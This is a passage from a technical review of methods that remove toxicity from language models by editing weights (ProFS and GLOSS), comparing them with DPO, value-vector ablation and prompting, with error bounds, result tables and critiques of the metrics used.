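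This probably explains why the third and fourth singular vectors at layer 14 of GPT-2 promoted words about opinions and nations, even though those directions should have cancelled under the factor model. An edit with *k* = 2 does not remove them, but one with *k* = 10 may well remove some topic directions along with the toxic ones.

### How accurately SVD finds the subspace

Noise tilts the singular vectors away from the true toxic subspace. Standard results on how singular vectors respond to noise limit the tilt:

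$$\|P - P_{B^*}\|_{\text{op}} \le \frac{c_k\,\|G\|_{\text{op}}}{\sigma_k\big(F(B^*)^\top\big)}.$$

Here *P* is the projection that ProFS finds, $P_{B^*}$ is the ideal one, and $c_k$ is a constant. The left side is the sine of the largest angle between the two subspaces. It is 0 if they coincide and 1 if ProFS misses some toxic direction completely. On the right, $\|G\|_{\text{op}}$ is the strength of the noise in its strongest direction and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the weakest of the *k* toxic directions in the data.

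The bound is therefore tight when toxicity produces large, consistent differences between paired texts, and loose when even one kind of toxicity is faint or rare in the sample. It is also loose if *k* exceeds the true number of toxic directions, because $\sigma_k$ is then zero. A sine can't exceed 1, so the inequality is uninformative when its right side is greater than 1.

For a single toxic direction and independent random noise of unit variance, the bound becomes

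$$\|P - P_{B^*}\|_{\text{op}} \le \frac{c\,(\sqrt{N} + \sqrt{d})}{\|F\|\,\|B^*\|}.$$

Since $\|F\|$ grows as $\sqrt{N}$, the right side is proportional to $1 + \sqrt{d/N}$ for a given model. In GPT-2 medium this factor is 5.5 for 50 pairs, 2.4 for 500 and 2.0 for 1,000, and it never falls below 1. So more data should help a lot at first and then very little. The measured toxicity of GPT-2 medium roughly follows that pattern.

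| Pairs | Toxicity after DPO (%) | Toxicity after ProFS (%) | Perplexity after ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 47.7 | 42.6 | 31.2 |
| 20 | 47.5 | 38.7 | 32.0 |
| 50 | 47.4 | 30.6 | 31.4 |
| 100 | 46.1 | 28.6 | 32.4 |
| 500 | 37.6 | 26.8 | 32.5 |
| 1,000 | 37.6 | 26.6 | 32.3 |

Results with 20 pairs or fewer are unreliable, with standard deviations of four to seven points across three random samples. With 50 pairs, ProFS achieved most of its effect, while DPO achieved almost none of its own. Fluency suffered even with five pairs, when ProFS had made about a third of its eventual cut in toxicity but had already caused half of the eventual rise in perplexity.

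When noise is equally strong in every direction, the bound overestimates the error for very large samples. Such noise lengthens all directions equally, so the true error keeps shrinking as *N* grows. But more data doesn't remove consistent differences between the texts, because the SVD treats any consistent difference as signal. If toxic texts are also consistently more casual than their partners, as GPT-2's second toxic direction suggests, no amount of data will separate toxicity from casualness.

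The strength of the signal also varies between layers. Duan and colleagues add a strength factor for each layer to the model and argue that ProFS mostly picks up noise where that factor is small. When they ran the extraction on a small Qwen3 model with 500 pairs, the top direction in the last layer promoted "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic". ProFS would delete that direction because it edits every layer up to and including the last.

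### Comparison with DPO

In their main experiment, Uppaal and colleagues used 500 pairs for ProFS and 2,000 for DPO, and averaged the results over three random samples. Mistral-SFT is Mistral 7B further trained on example conversations.

| Model | Toxicity (%): original | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity: original | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0 | 36.4 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 32.5 |
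| Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 36.4 | 30.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 | 45.3 | 43.5 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 | 43.7 | 37.4 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 14.5 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO in four of the five models, all except Mistral-SFT, though neither method reduced it much in OPT. But ProFS also made every model except OPT less fluent, raising perplexity by 7–10%. In OPT, perplexity fell. DPO raised perplexity by more than 2% only in GPT-J.

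Average accuracy on the seven multiple-choice tests changed by about a point at most. For Mistral 7B, the paper reports averages of 65.3% for DPO and 63.6% for ProFS, but its scores for the individual tests average 64.6% and 63.2%, compared with 64.2% for the original model. Some individual scores changed more than the average. ProFS lowered Mistral's score by three points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, and by two to three points on two tests of reading and inference, while scores on two other tests rose slightly.

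These results show that ProFS works better than DPO with little data, but not that it works better than fully trained DPO. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium on the same collection until the loss on held-out pairs stopped improving, which took about 6,000 pairs. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, used the full set of 24,576 pairs. Their DPO runs cut the toxicity score by 61% for GPT-2 medium (from 0.545 to 0.210) and 62% for Mistral 7B (from 0.507 to 0.191), compared with 44% and 28% for ProFS. The unedited models' scores differ between their study and the ProFS study, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the gap on Mistral is large. More thorough training also did more damage, raising perplexity by about 7% for GPT-2 and 28% for Mistral.

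Uppaal and colleagues also compared ProFS on GPT-2 medium with methods that act while the model is generating text. DExperts, which adjusts the word probabilities using two additional models, reduced toxicity to 13.9%, but the perplexity of the generated text, as scored by a larger model, rose from 18.5 to 26.4. Toxification Reversal runs the model twice, once to find a toxic direction in the attention heads and once to steer away from it. It reached 27.9% toxicity and a perplexity of 18.7, about the same as ProFS at 26.8% and 19.0, and it needs no paired data. ProFS's main advantage over it is that the edited model needs only one pass.

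### Preferences other than toxicity

The same procedure can use any set of preferred and rejected texts. Uppaal and colleagues changed Mistral 7B with ProFS and, separately, with DPO, giving each method 500 pairs from HH-Golden, a collection of conversations about being helpful and harmless in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. They then used GPT-4o mini to compare each changed model's answers with the original model's. It chose the ProFS model's answers 78.2% of the time and the DPO model's 74.1%. Its choices had matched the dataset's own labels on 93.2% of the training pairs.

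DPO had no data advantage here, so this is a fairer comparison of the methods at small sample sizes. It is weaker evidence about harmlessness, because GPT-4's answers also differ from the rejected ones in style and quality. A subspace extracted from these pairs presumably includes some of those differences, and the judge scored answers for detail and creativity as well as harm.

On another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, which sorts examples by type of harm, the edited Mistral beat the original in all 19 categories, with win rates from 56% for mental manipulation to 88% for cybersecurity. A winning answer was not always a clear refusal. When a user asked how to build a fake banking site to steal colleagues' passwords, the original model gave an irrelevant explanation of web encryption. The edited model first wrote that this was impossible, then that the user could try, would probably succeed and would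 probably get caught. GPT-4 preferred the edited model's answer.

In a few other examples, the edited models could still discuss offensive language. When asked for the history of a common swear word, a Mistral model with the toxicity edit described the word's Germanic origins. The edit evidently did not delete all knowledge of the word, but these examples are too few to determine how much it removed.

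### Mislabelled pairs

Annotators often disagree about what is toxic, so some pairs in a real dataset will have swapped labels. To measure the effect, Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels of a random share of 500 pairs before applying each method to GPT-2 medium.

| Pairs with swapped labels | Toxicity after DPO (%) | Toxicity after ProFS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6 | 26.8 |
| 10% | 42.1 | 26.5 |
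| 20% | 44.6 | 26.7 |
| 30% | 45.8 | 26.8 |
| 40% | 48.0 | 27.3 |
| 50% | 51.4 | 28.2 |

With half the labels wrong, DPO made the model slightly more toxic than the unedited one, while ProFS worked almost as well as before. The explanation is a short piece of algebra. Swapping the labels of pair *i* turns its row $t_i$ into $-t_i$. The right singular vectors of *T* are the eigenvectors of

$$T^\top T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i t_i^\top,$$

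and $(-t_i)(-t_i)^\top = t_i t_i^\top$, so the sum stays the same however many rows change sign.

This argument holds $\mu$ fixed, but step 3 computes $\mu$ from the texts labeled harmless, some of which are now toxic. In the earlier example, swapping the second pair changes the mean from (0, 0, 4) to (0, 1, 3.5), and the procedure then finds the direction (0, 0.96, -0.27) instead of (0, 1, 0). Editing along this direction would leave 7.5% of a purely toxic output on the toxic axis and remove 7.5% of a pure common-word output, which step 3 should have protected.

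ProFS as a whole is therefore not exactly invariant to swapped labels. In GPT-2 medium, the mean toxic and mean harmless vectors point in almost the same direction at every layer, so mixing them barely changes the direction of $\mu$. This fits the small increase in the table, from 26.8% to 28.2%, which is about as large as the variation between runs.

ProFS tolerates swapped labels because it hardly uses them: it removes the directions along which paired texts differ most, regardless of which text is toxic. Other errors in the data can still make it remove the wrong directions. A pair without a toxic text, like the one about netball, contributes only differences of topic, and these differences are even larger when the two texts have unrelated subjects. The experiment didn't test either kind of error.

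### Is ProFS a denoised DPO step?

Both methods learn from pairs, and Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS amounts to a "denoised" version of a single DPO step. DPO trains a model $\pi$ while keeping a frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the original. For a prompt *q* with a harmless answer $y^{\text{s}}$ and a toxic answer $y^{\text{t}}$, it minimises $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ and

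$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{\text{s}} \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{\text{s}} \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{\text{t}} \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{\text{t}} \mid q)}\right].$$

The constant $\beta$, which was 0.1 in these experiments, sets how strongly the loss reacts to a change in the two probabilities. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the gradient for one pair as

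$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y^{\text{s}} \mid q) - \nabla\log\pi(y^{\text{t}} \mid q)\big].$$

Before the first step, the two models are identical, so *m* = 0 and every pair has the same weight, $\sigma(0) = 1/2$.

To connect this with ProFS, the argument replaces the network with a much simpler logistic model. A single matrix *M* acts on a hidden vector *x*, and the probability of the next token *y* is proportional to $\exp(e_y \cdot Mx)$, where $e_y$ is the token's output embedding. For answers of one token, and leaving aside the factor of 1/2, the first gradient is then

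$$\nabla_M \mathcal{L} = -\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(e_{y_i^{\text{s}}}\,(x_i^{\text{s}})^\top - e_{y_i^{\text{t}}}\,(x_i^{\text{t}})^\top\Big).$$

This resembles the differences between paired vectors in $T_0$. Substituting the factor model for the *x* vectors gives a term containing the toxic directions *B*, and others for frequent words, context and noise. DPO must average out the noise over many pairs, whereas SVD finds the strongest directions at once. On this account, ProFS needs less data because it performs a less noisy version of the same update.

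The derivation has a gap, however. The exact derivative in the logistic model is

$$\nabla_M \log\pi(y \mid x) = \big(e_y - \bar{e}(x)\big)\,x^\top,$$

where $\bar{e}(x)$ is the average of all output embeddings, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives them. The argument drops $\bar{e}(x)$ on the grounds that it cancels between the two answers. It does so in general only if both answers follow the same hidden vector *x*, and then the gradient is proportional to $(e_{y^{\text{s}}} - e_{y^{\text{t}}})\,x^\top$, which contains no difference between hidden vectors at all.

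Work on longer answers has the same restriction. According to *TAB-PO* (2026), the contributions of the two answers cancel while their tokens are identical, so DPO learns only from the first differing token onwards. The answers still share a hidden vector at that token, but after it their contexts differ and the $\bar{e}$ terms remain. *MetaSteer* (2026) treats its linear formula for DPO as exact only for a single next token after a shared prompt, and approximate beyond that.

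In the logistic model's gradient, the toxic directions come from $x^\top$, on the right, so they concern the input to *M*. ProFS instead multiplies *W* from the left, which changes the output of *W*. The left factor of the gradient is a combination of output embeddings, so the analogy works only if the toxic directions in the hidden vectors resemble the difference between the embeddings of toxic and harmless words. They do to some extent, since the first singular vectors in GPT-2 promote swear words. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) also describes DPO as a low-rank steering mechanism, one that pushes the model's activity along only a few directions.

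Better evidence comes from the overlap, mentioned earlier, between DPO's first update and the toxic subspace in the real network. Uppaal and colleagues calculated the first gradient *D* for each output matrix in GPT-2 medium, using 8, 32 and 128 pairs, and measured the overlap as the ratio

$$\frac{\|PD\|_F}{\|D\|_F},$$

which is 1 if the gradient lies entirely in ProFS's toxic subspace. Here *P* multiplies from the left, as in the edit itself. For a random matrix and two directions, the ratio would be about $\sqrt{2/1024} = 0.04$. The measured ratio rose with the number of pairs. It was also higher in later layers, as the embedding argument predicts, because the last blocks have the most direct influence on word scores. But it stayed below one half in every layer. Since its square is the share of the squared norm, more than three-quarters of the gradient by that measure lay outside the subspace.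 Some of the remainder is surely noise from small samples, but the ratio can't show how much of it is useful learning.

The label experiment is harder to reconcile with the claim. A DPO step depends on which answer is labeled toxic, so swapping every label reverses the step, and swapping a random half makes the average gradient roughly zero. Removing the noise from that gradient would leave almost no edit, yet ProFS makes almost the same edit as with correct labels. The projection also removes the whole component at once, so applying it again changes nothing, whereas the size of a gradient step depends on the learning rate and a second step moves the weights further.

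A single step is a poor guide to a full training run. As the model learns a pair, *m* grows and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks, so later updates concentrate on pairs that the model still gets wrong. Uppaal and colleagues found that fully trained DPO and ProFS affect GPT-2's output similarly, making swear words less likely and common words more likely layer by layer. However, the two methods change the weights quite differently. Lee and colleagues found that after DPO every weight vector in GPT-2 medium, including the toxic value vectors, still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Many small changes had combined to shift the residual stream so that it activated the toxic value vectors less.

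Yang and colleagues found a similarly diffuse pattern in four models. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of hidden units contributed less to the toxic direction, and nearly all the others contributed more. Setting the activations of only the most toxic units to their post-DPO levels, in a model that had not undergone DPO, reproduced at most 24% of DPO's effect. Consistent with this, *REPO* reports that linear classifiers can still find harmful directions in models after DPO and similar training.

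DPO is easy to reverse because it leaves the toxic value vectors in place. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of just seven of those vectors by ten, the toxicity score of the DPO-trained model rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about the same as before training. In a block edited with ProFS, larger keys could not bring back the deleted component.

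## GLOSS: one toxic subspace shared by all layers

ProFS looks for toxicity in each layer separately. Duan and colleagues argue that the signal in many layers is too weak for this to work. Their method, GLOSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression), pools directions from all layers into one subspace and removes that subspace from every layer it edits. They arrived at this method partly by testing a simpler one, switching off the value vectors that promote toxic words.

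### Switching off toxic value vectors

Lee and colleagues had already identified such vectors in GPT-2 medium. They trained a linear classifier on 561,808 online comments to tell toxic text from harmless text, then took the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the classifier's weights. Some promote swear words, and others promote insults such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "losers".

In *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, the first version of their study of DPO, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) switched off the most toxic vectors by setting the activity of the corresponding hidden units to zero.

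| Value vectors switched off in GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| 100 most toxic | 0.403 | 22.0 |
| 1,000 most toxic | 0.436 | 27.3 |
| 100 most toxic with positive average activity | 0.384 | 21.8 |
| 1,000 most toxic with positive average activity | 0.320 | 30.0 |
| 2,000 most toxic with positive average activity | 0.319 | 29.1 |

Switching off 1,000 vectors worked worse than switching off 100 because a vector's effect depends on the sign of its coefficient. GPT-2's nonlinearity turns negative inputs into small negative outputs, and 87% of the model's hidden units have negative activity on average. A toxic value vector with a negative coefficient pushes the residual stream away from toxicity, so switching it off makes the output more toxic. Leaving those vectors on helped, but toxicity still fell by less than a third while perplexity rose by about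 a third. ProFS cut toxicity in the same model by 44% and raised perplexity by 9%, although the two studies measured both quantities differently.

The arithmetic of the block explains why so much toxicity survives. The output's component along a toxic direction *v* is

$$v \cdot y = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,(v \cdot w_i).$$

Suppose that five strongly toxic vectors each have a component of 2 along *v* and a coefficient of 0.3, while 4,000 other vectors each have a component of -0.1 and a coefficient of -0.02. The five together contribute 3. Each of the 4,000 contributes only 0.002, but together they contribute 8. Switching off the five strongly toxic vectors therefore leaves 8 of the original 11. Projection sets $v \cdot w_i$ to zero for every *i*, so it also removes the contribution of the 4,000 vectors, which no search for toxic vectors would find.

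Real models add toxicity in this second way. Yang and colleagues looked at the hidden units in GPT-2 medium whose contribution to the toxic direction fell after DPO training, and added up the reductions. Vectors that point away from toxicity but had negative coefficients accounted for 37% of the total, the largest share. Toxic vectors with positive coefficients accounted for 32%.

Duan and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and Qwen3-0.6B. Switching off the 500 most toxic vectors lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3. They conclude that the remaining vectors can "reconstruct" toxic content. The experiment doesn't show that the network compensates for the missing vectors, as "reconstruct" implies. The other 97,804 of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 value vectors may simply have kept contributing what they did before.

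An experiment by Lee and colleagues supports working with directions instead of individual vectors. They took one toxic value vector from layer 19 and subtracted a multiple of it from the last layer's residual stream while GPT-2 generated text. Toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.305, slightly further than when Yang and colleagues switched off 2,000 vectors, and perplexity rose only to 23.3. The subtraction moves the stream along the toxic direction regardless of which hidden units contributed to it.

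### Separate or shared directions

The case against ProFS is that, in some layers, the strongest direction it finds promotes words unrelated to toxicity. Duan and colleagues ran the ProFS extraction on 500 pairs and projected each layer's first singular vector onto the output embeddings to see which tokens it promoted. In GPT-2 medium, the middle layers gave swear words, but the first layer gave "Painter", "proper" and "favour", the second-to-last gave single letters, and the last gave "and", "the" and "a". Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar pattern, except that one middle layer gave "ratified" and fragments of "municipal" and "international".

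The early layers are weak evidence against ProFS, because it doesn't edit them and their word lists are unreliable. The late layers are stronger evidence, since ProFS does edit them and the output embeddings are most reliable there. But the test covers only the first singular vector, and ProFS removes between two and ten per layer, so it may still remove a toxic direction that ranks lower.

The argument for a shared subspace has two parts. The first is a transfer test. Duan and colleagues averaged a model's vectors over 1,000 harmless Wikipedia sentences, added 100 times a toxic direction *d* from a middle layer, and read the result through the output embeddings *E*. At both the first and the last layer, the top words changed from harmless ones to swear words. But this result was almost certain in advance, since

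$$E(x + 100\,d) = Ex + 100\,Ed,$$

and the second term is the same whichever layer *x* comes from. The researchers already knew that *Ed* ranks swear words highest, so a large enough multiple will always bring them to the top. The test establishes nothing about whether an early layer uses *d*.

Duan and colleagues compared the toxic directions of different layers and found some pairs with a cosine similarity close to 1, such as layers 13 and 14 in GPT-2 and layers 20 and 21 in Qwen3. They extracted these directions from the feed-forward blocks' own outputs. If they had used the residual stream, neighbouring layers would have looked alike because each layer's stream contains everything the previous layers added. Other layers had toxic directions that differed from one another, so the evidence suggests that there are a few toxic directions, each of which recurs in several layers.

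If that is right, it makes sense to remove the whole set from every edited layer, including layers where the extraction finds only noise. The projection doesn't affect a block that never writes along a shared toxic direction, but a block that uses the direction for a harmless function loses some of that function.

### How GLOSS builds the subspace

GLOSS starts from the same kind of data as ProFS, usually 500 pairs of toxic and harmless texts, and proceeds as follows:

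1. In each layer, run the ProFS extraction on the feed-forward block's outputs. The top *k* right singular vectors become candidates.
2. Multiply each candidate *v* by the output embeddings and take the *m* words it promotes most, $T_v$. Its score is the share of them that appear in a list of bad words, *B*:

$$s(v) = \frac{|T_v \cap B|}{m}.$$

3. Pool the candidates from all layers and keep those whose score exceeds $\mu_s + c\,\sigma_s$, where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores.
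4. Apply principal component analysis to the surviving directions, and keep the fewest components that account for a chosen share of their variance, $\eta$. These become the columns of *V*.
5. Replace *W* with $(I - VV^\top)W$ in every layer from a chosen starting point onwards.

Suppose the average score is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.15. With *c* = 2, GLOSS keeps a candidate only if more than 40% of its top words are on the list. A layer whose candidates are all noise then contributes nothing to *V*, which is how GLOSS avoids the problem with late layers.

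The resulting subspaces are small, with dimensions between 0.17% and 0.27% of each model's width. Duan and colleagues removed 8 directions from Qwen3-8B (*c* = 2, $\eta$ = 0.8), 14 from Qwen3-14B, 7 from Llama 3.1 8B and 8 from Gemma 2 9B.

Anyone who reimplements GLOSS has to resolve two inconsistencies in the paper's settings table. The table lists τ, the paper's symbol for the threshold, as 1.0 or 2.0. The threshold is a share of words and can't exceed 1, so these numbers must be the multiplier *c*. The table also lists layers 16–48 as the edited layers of Qwen3-14B, which has only 40 layers.

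The sign of each candidate matters more. Singular value decomposition determines a direction only up to its sign, so it may return *-v* instead of *v*. The projection is the same either way, but the score differs because the top words of *-v* are the ones that *v* suppresses most. The published formula checks only one sign, so a toxic direction returned with its sign flipped would score zero, and step 3 would discard it. Scoring both *v* and *-v* and keeping the higher score fixes this.

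Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average of the data, which can remove the direction the data share. For example, the surviving directions (1, 0.1) and (1, -0.1) are almost identical. Their average is (1, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.1) and (0, -0.1), so the analysis would return the second axis, along which they differ, and miss the first, which they share. Skipping the subtraction avoids this problem. Duan and colleagues don't specify which version they used, but their leading components promote swear words, so their analysis evidently kept the shared direction.

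### What "fluency" and "consistency" measure

Besides toxicity and perplexity, Duan and colleagues report two scores from research on editing facts in language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used both to check whether an edited model still wrote normal text.

"Fluency" here is the entropy of the two-word and three-word sequences in the model's output. If $f_2(g)$ and $f_3(g)$ are the relative frequencies of each sequence *g*, the formula in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) is

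$$-\frac{2}{3}\sum_g f_2(g)\log_2 f_2(g) \;-\; \frac{4}{3}\sum_g f_3(g)\log_2 f_3(g).$$

Duan and colleagues print a plus sign before the second term. This must be a misprint, since a plus sign would normally make the score negative, and all of their scores are above 4.

A text that repeats one word forever scores zero, and a text that never repeats a sequence gets the highest possible score for its length. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) describes the measure as a test for excessive repetition, which is all it detects. Words drawn at random from a dictionary would score near the maximum, and *See the Unseen* (2024) argues that a measure that rewards varied vocabulary isn't fluency in the ordinary sense.

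Human readers notice problems that the score misses. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, two methods of editing GPT-2 XL had almost identical entropy scores, 621.9 and 621.4 (that study multiplies the values by 100). But fifteen volunteers who compared texts from models edited by each method were 1.3 times less likely to rate the first method's text as more fluent.

"Consistency" is the cosine similarity between the word counts of the generated text and those of a Wikipedia text on the same subject, with rare words given more weight. Staying on topic raises the score, but word order doesn't affect it, so a jumbled text on the right subject can score as well as a coherent one.

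### Results on four models

Duan and colleagues measured toxicity on the hard subset of RealToxicityPrompts and on about 1,500 longer English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Method | Toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | Toxicity (PolygloToxicityPrompts) | Perplexity | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 0.452 | 0.614 | 10.60 | 5.414 | 0.436 |
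| | Self-Examination | 0.243 | 0.142 | 10.62 | 5.414 | 0.435 |
| | DPO | 0.392 | 0.376 | 11.28 | 5.406 | 0.422 |
| | ProFS | 0.317 | 0.388 | 12.47 | 5.246 | 0.412 |
| | GLOSS | 0.253 | 0.134 | 11.38 | 5.351 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3-14B | Original | 0.469 | 0.552 | 9.67 | 5.586 | 0.486 |
| | Self-Examination | 0.242 | 0.225 | 9.66 | 5.571 | 0.496 |
| | DPO | 0.292 | 0.372 | 9.92 | 5.348 | 0.432 |
| | ProFS | 0.227 | 0.273 | 10.75 | 4.719 | 0.362 |
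| | GLOSS | 0.214 | 0.242 | 10.14 | 5.423 | 0.378 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 0.427 | 0.643 | 9.71 | 5.442 | 0.389 |
| | Self-Examination | 0.248 | 0.175 | 9.71 | 5.437 | 0.389 |
| | DPO | 0.275 | 0.293 | 10.71 | 5.284 | 0.362 |
| | ProFS | 0.296 | 0.183 | 11.59 | 4.243 | 0.325 |
| | GLOSS | 0.245 | 0.161 | 11.16 | 5.165 | 0.339 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Original | 0.424 | 0.459 | 15.76 | 5.401 | 0.364 |
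| | Self-Examination | 0.276 | 0.285 | 15.87 | 5.403 | 0.365 |
| | DPO | 0.291 | 0.256 | 15.16 | 5.209 | 0.341 |
| | ProFS | 0.231 | 0.268 | 18.76 | 4.219 | 0.311 |
| | GLOSS | 0.228 | 0.215 | 17.37 | 4.938 | 0.358 |

GLOSS beats ProFS on every measure in all four models and in the two others that Duan and colleagues tested, Qwen3-4B and GPT-J. Removing random subspaces of the same size barely changed toxicity, so the choice of directions matters.

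It is harder to judge how much of GLOSS's advantage over ProFS comes from sharing one subspace. In the Qwen3 models, GLOSS starts editing three to nine layers earlier, and starting earlier tends to lower toxicity by itself. The two methods edit the same layers in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, so those comparisons are fairer. On RealToxicityPrompts, GLOSS's toxicity score is clearly lower than ProFS's in Llama (0.245 against 0.296) but almost the same in Gemma (0.228 against 0.231). The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs, and a gap of 0.003 could easily be chance.

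The difference in repetition is much larger. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* describes the fluency score as a weighted average, so with these weights the sum in the formula should be halved. On that reading, a one-point drop halves the effective number of different sequences in the text. For Llama 3.1, this number falls from 43 in the original model to 36 with GLOSS and 19 with ProFS. Some improvement over ProFS is unsurprising, because GLOSS removes fewer directions (7 from Llama and 8 from Gemma, compared with 10 from each) and its filter excludes directions that promote ordinary words from removal.

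The claim that GLOSS preserves ability better does not hold against DPO. GLOSS cut toxicity more in all four models, but DPO had lower perplexity in all four and higher fluency and consistency in three. In Llama 3.1, GLOSS reached slightly lower toxicity than DPO (0.245 compared with 0.275) but did slightly worse on all three measures of ability. The case for GLOSS is stronger in Qwen3-8B, where it lowered toxicity to 0.253, compared with 0.392 for DPO, and the other scores were nearly equal.

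As in the comparison with ProFS, DPO could have removed more toxicity with more than 2,000 training pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, fuller DPO training by Yang and colleagues cut toxicity by 51%, from 0.496 to 0.241, but roughly doubled perplexity. GLOSS cut toxicity by 43%, and the DPO run in the table cut it by 36%. On this evidence, GLOSS is a good option for a large cut in toxicity from little data, while light DPO training does less damage if a smaller cut is enough.

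The strongest competitor, Self-Examination, changes no weights. The model rates its own answer for harm. If the rating exceeds 0.5, the model tries again, up to three times, and then refuses to answer. In Qwen3-8B this lowered toxicity to 0.243, slightly below GLOSS, while perplexity rose from 10.60 to 10.62. Self-Examination roughly matched GLOSS in Llama 3.1 and did worse in Gemma 2.

The near-zero change in perplexity is partly an artefact of the measure, because a procedure that only checks finished answers can't affect perplexity on existing text. The table omits the procedure's real drawbacks, which are the extra computation for every check and retry and the questions that go unanswered. A company that runs a model on its own servers may find these acceptable, but the procedure doesn't help a developer who publishes the weights, because any user can leave out the check. Self-Reminder,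 a simpler prompting method, puts an instruction to be responsible before each prompt. It also left perplexity almost unchanged but reduced toxicity much less, to 0.343 in Qwen3-8B and 0.423 in Qwen3-14B.

GLOSS also seems to need more data than ProFS, even though one argument for GLOSS was that small samples make the extraction noisy. With 50 pairs, GLOSS lowered the toxicity of Qwen3-8B only from 0.452 to 0.428, about an eighth of the reduction it eventually achieved, and raised perplexity to 13.2. With 500 pairs, toxicity and perplexity were both much lower, and 2,000 pairs brought no further gain. ProFS achieved about four-fifths of its full effect on GPT-2 medium with 50 pairs, though that model is very different from Qwen3-8B.

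### What the bad-word list misses

The word list determines which directions count as toxic. It comes from RealToxicityPrompts and contains only individual words, so it covers swearing and sexual vocabulary but not threats or stereotypes expressed in ordinary language. Among the toxic value vectors that Lee and colleagues found, one promotes "disgrace", "shameful", "coward" and "unacceptable". A direction like that would probably score close to zero, so GLOSS would leave it in the model.

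The list can also flag too much. In GPT-J, the second direction that GLOSS removed promotes "males", "females" and "sex" along with anatomical terms. In Qwen3-14B, the first promotes "sexually" and "pornography". Removing such directions may well make it harder for a model to write about medicine, sex education or sexual violence, and none of the measures in the table would detect this.

The published examples hint at the problem. One prompt breaks off in the middle of a news-like sentence in which a woman reports that a man "shoved his hand". The original Llama 3.1 continues with an account of a sexual assault and a lawsuit, which Detoxify scores at 0.879. In the edited model's version, which scores 0.121, the man reaches into the woman's bag and goes through her wallet. The edited Gemma 2 has him reaching for her purse, "not her body". The incomplete prompt allows either kind of continuation,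 and the original reported abuse without being abusive itself. A model that avoids the subject might be a poor choice for summarising court records. The edited Qwen3-14B wrote that the man pulled the woman towards him and tried to kiss her, and this scored only 0.172, presumably because it used no explicit words.

Detoxify also relies heavily on swear words, so both the method and its main test can miss toxic text that contains no swearing. A better check would use human raters, or a classifier trained on hostile text without swearing. Duan and colleagues point out that any other measure of toxicity, such as a classifier's score, could replace the list in step 2, but their experiments use only the list.

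### The May 2025 and January 2026 versions

The first version, *GloSS over Toxicity*, appeared in May 2025 and covered older models. It reported only toxicity and perplexity.

| Model | Toxicity: original | ProFS | GLOSS | Perplexity: original | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.480 | 0.268 | 0.208 | 29.70 | 32.50 | 32.31 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 13.24 | 14.53 | 14.52 |
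| OPT 6.7B | 0.465 | 0.435 | 0.352 | 14.67 | 13.83 | 14.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.425 | 0.304 | 0.271 | 7.49 | 7.99 | 7.95 |

The ProFS figures match those Uppaal and colleagues had published, so GLOSS and ProFS were probably not run side by side. GLOSS removed more toxicity at about the same perplexity as ProFS, except in OPT. The perplexity advantage appears only in the January version. That version replaced three of the four models and added the fluency and consistency scores, the second set of prompts and the prompting methods.

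The two versions also describe the toxic subspace differently. In the May version, Duan and colleagues took the five highest-scoring directions in GPT-2, from layers 14 to 21, and found them nearly identical. They agreed partly because of how they were selected, since directions that promote the same swear words are likely to point the same way. The January version reports several distinct toxic directions, which fits better with a method that removes more than one. The method removes 4 directions from GPT-2, 21 from OPT and 45 from Mistral, or 1.1% of Mistral's width.

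Some reported results make the versions hard to compare closely. Both report a toxicity of 0.283 for GPT-J with GLOSS, although the edit covers layers 15–28 in May and layers 8–28 in January. DPO's toxicity score for the same model falls from 0.437 to 0.367 between versions, while its perplexity stays at 13.96. Some numbers were probably carried over from one version to the next. The January lists of top words for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 are also identical to the May lists for OPT and Mistral. Models with different vocabularies are very unlikely to produce identical lists, so it isn't clear which words the removed directions promote in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

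## DAMA: projecting gender stereotypes out of feed-forward layers

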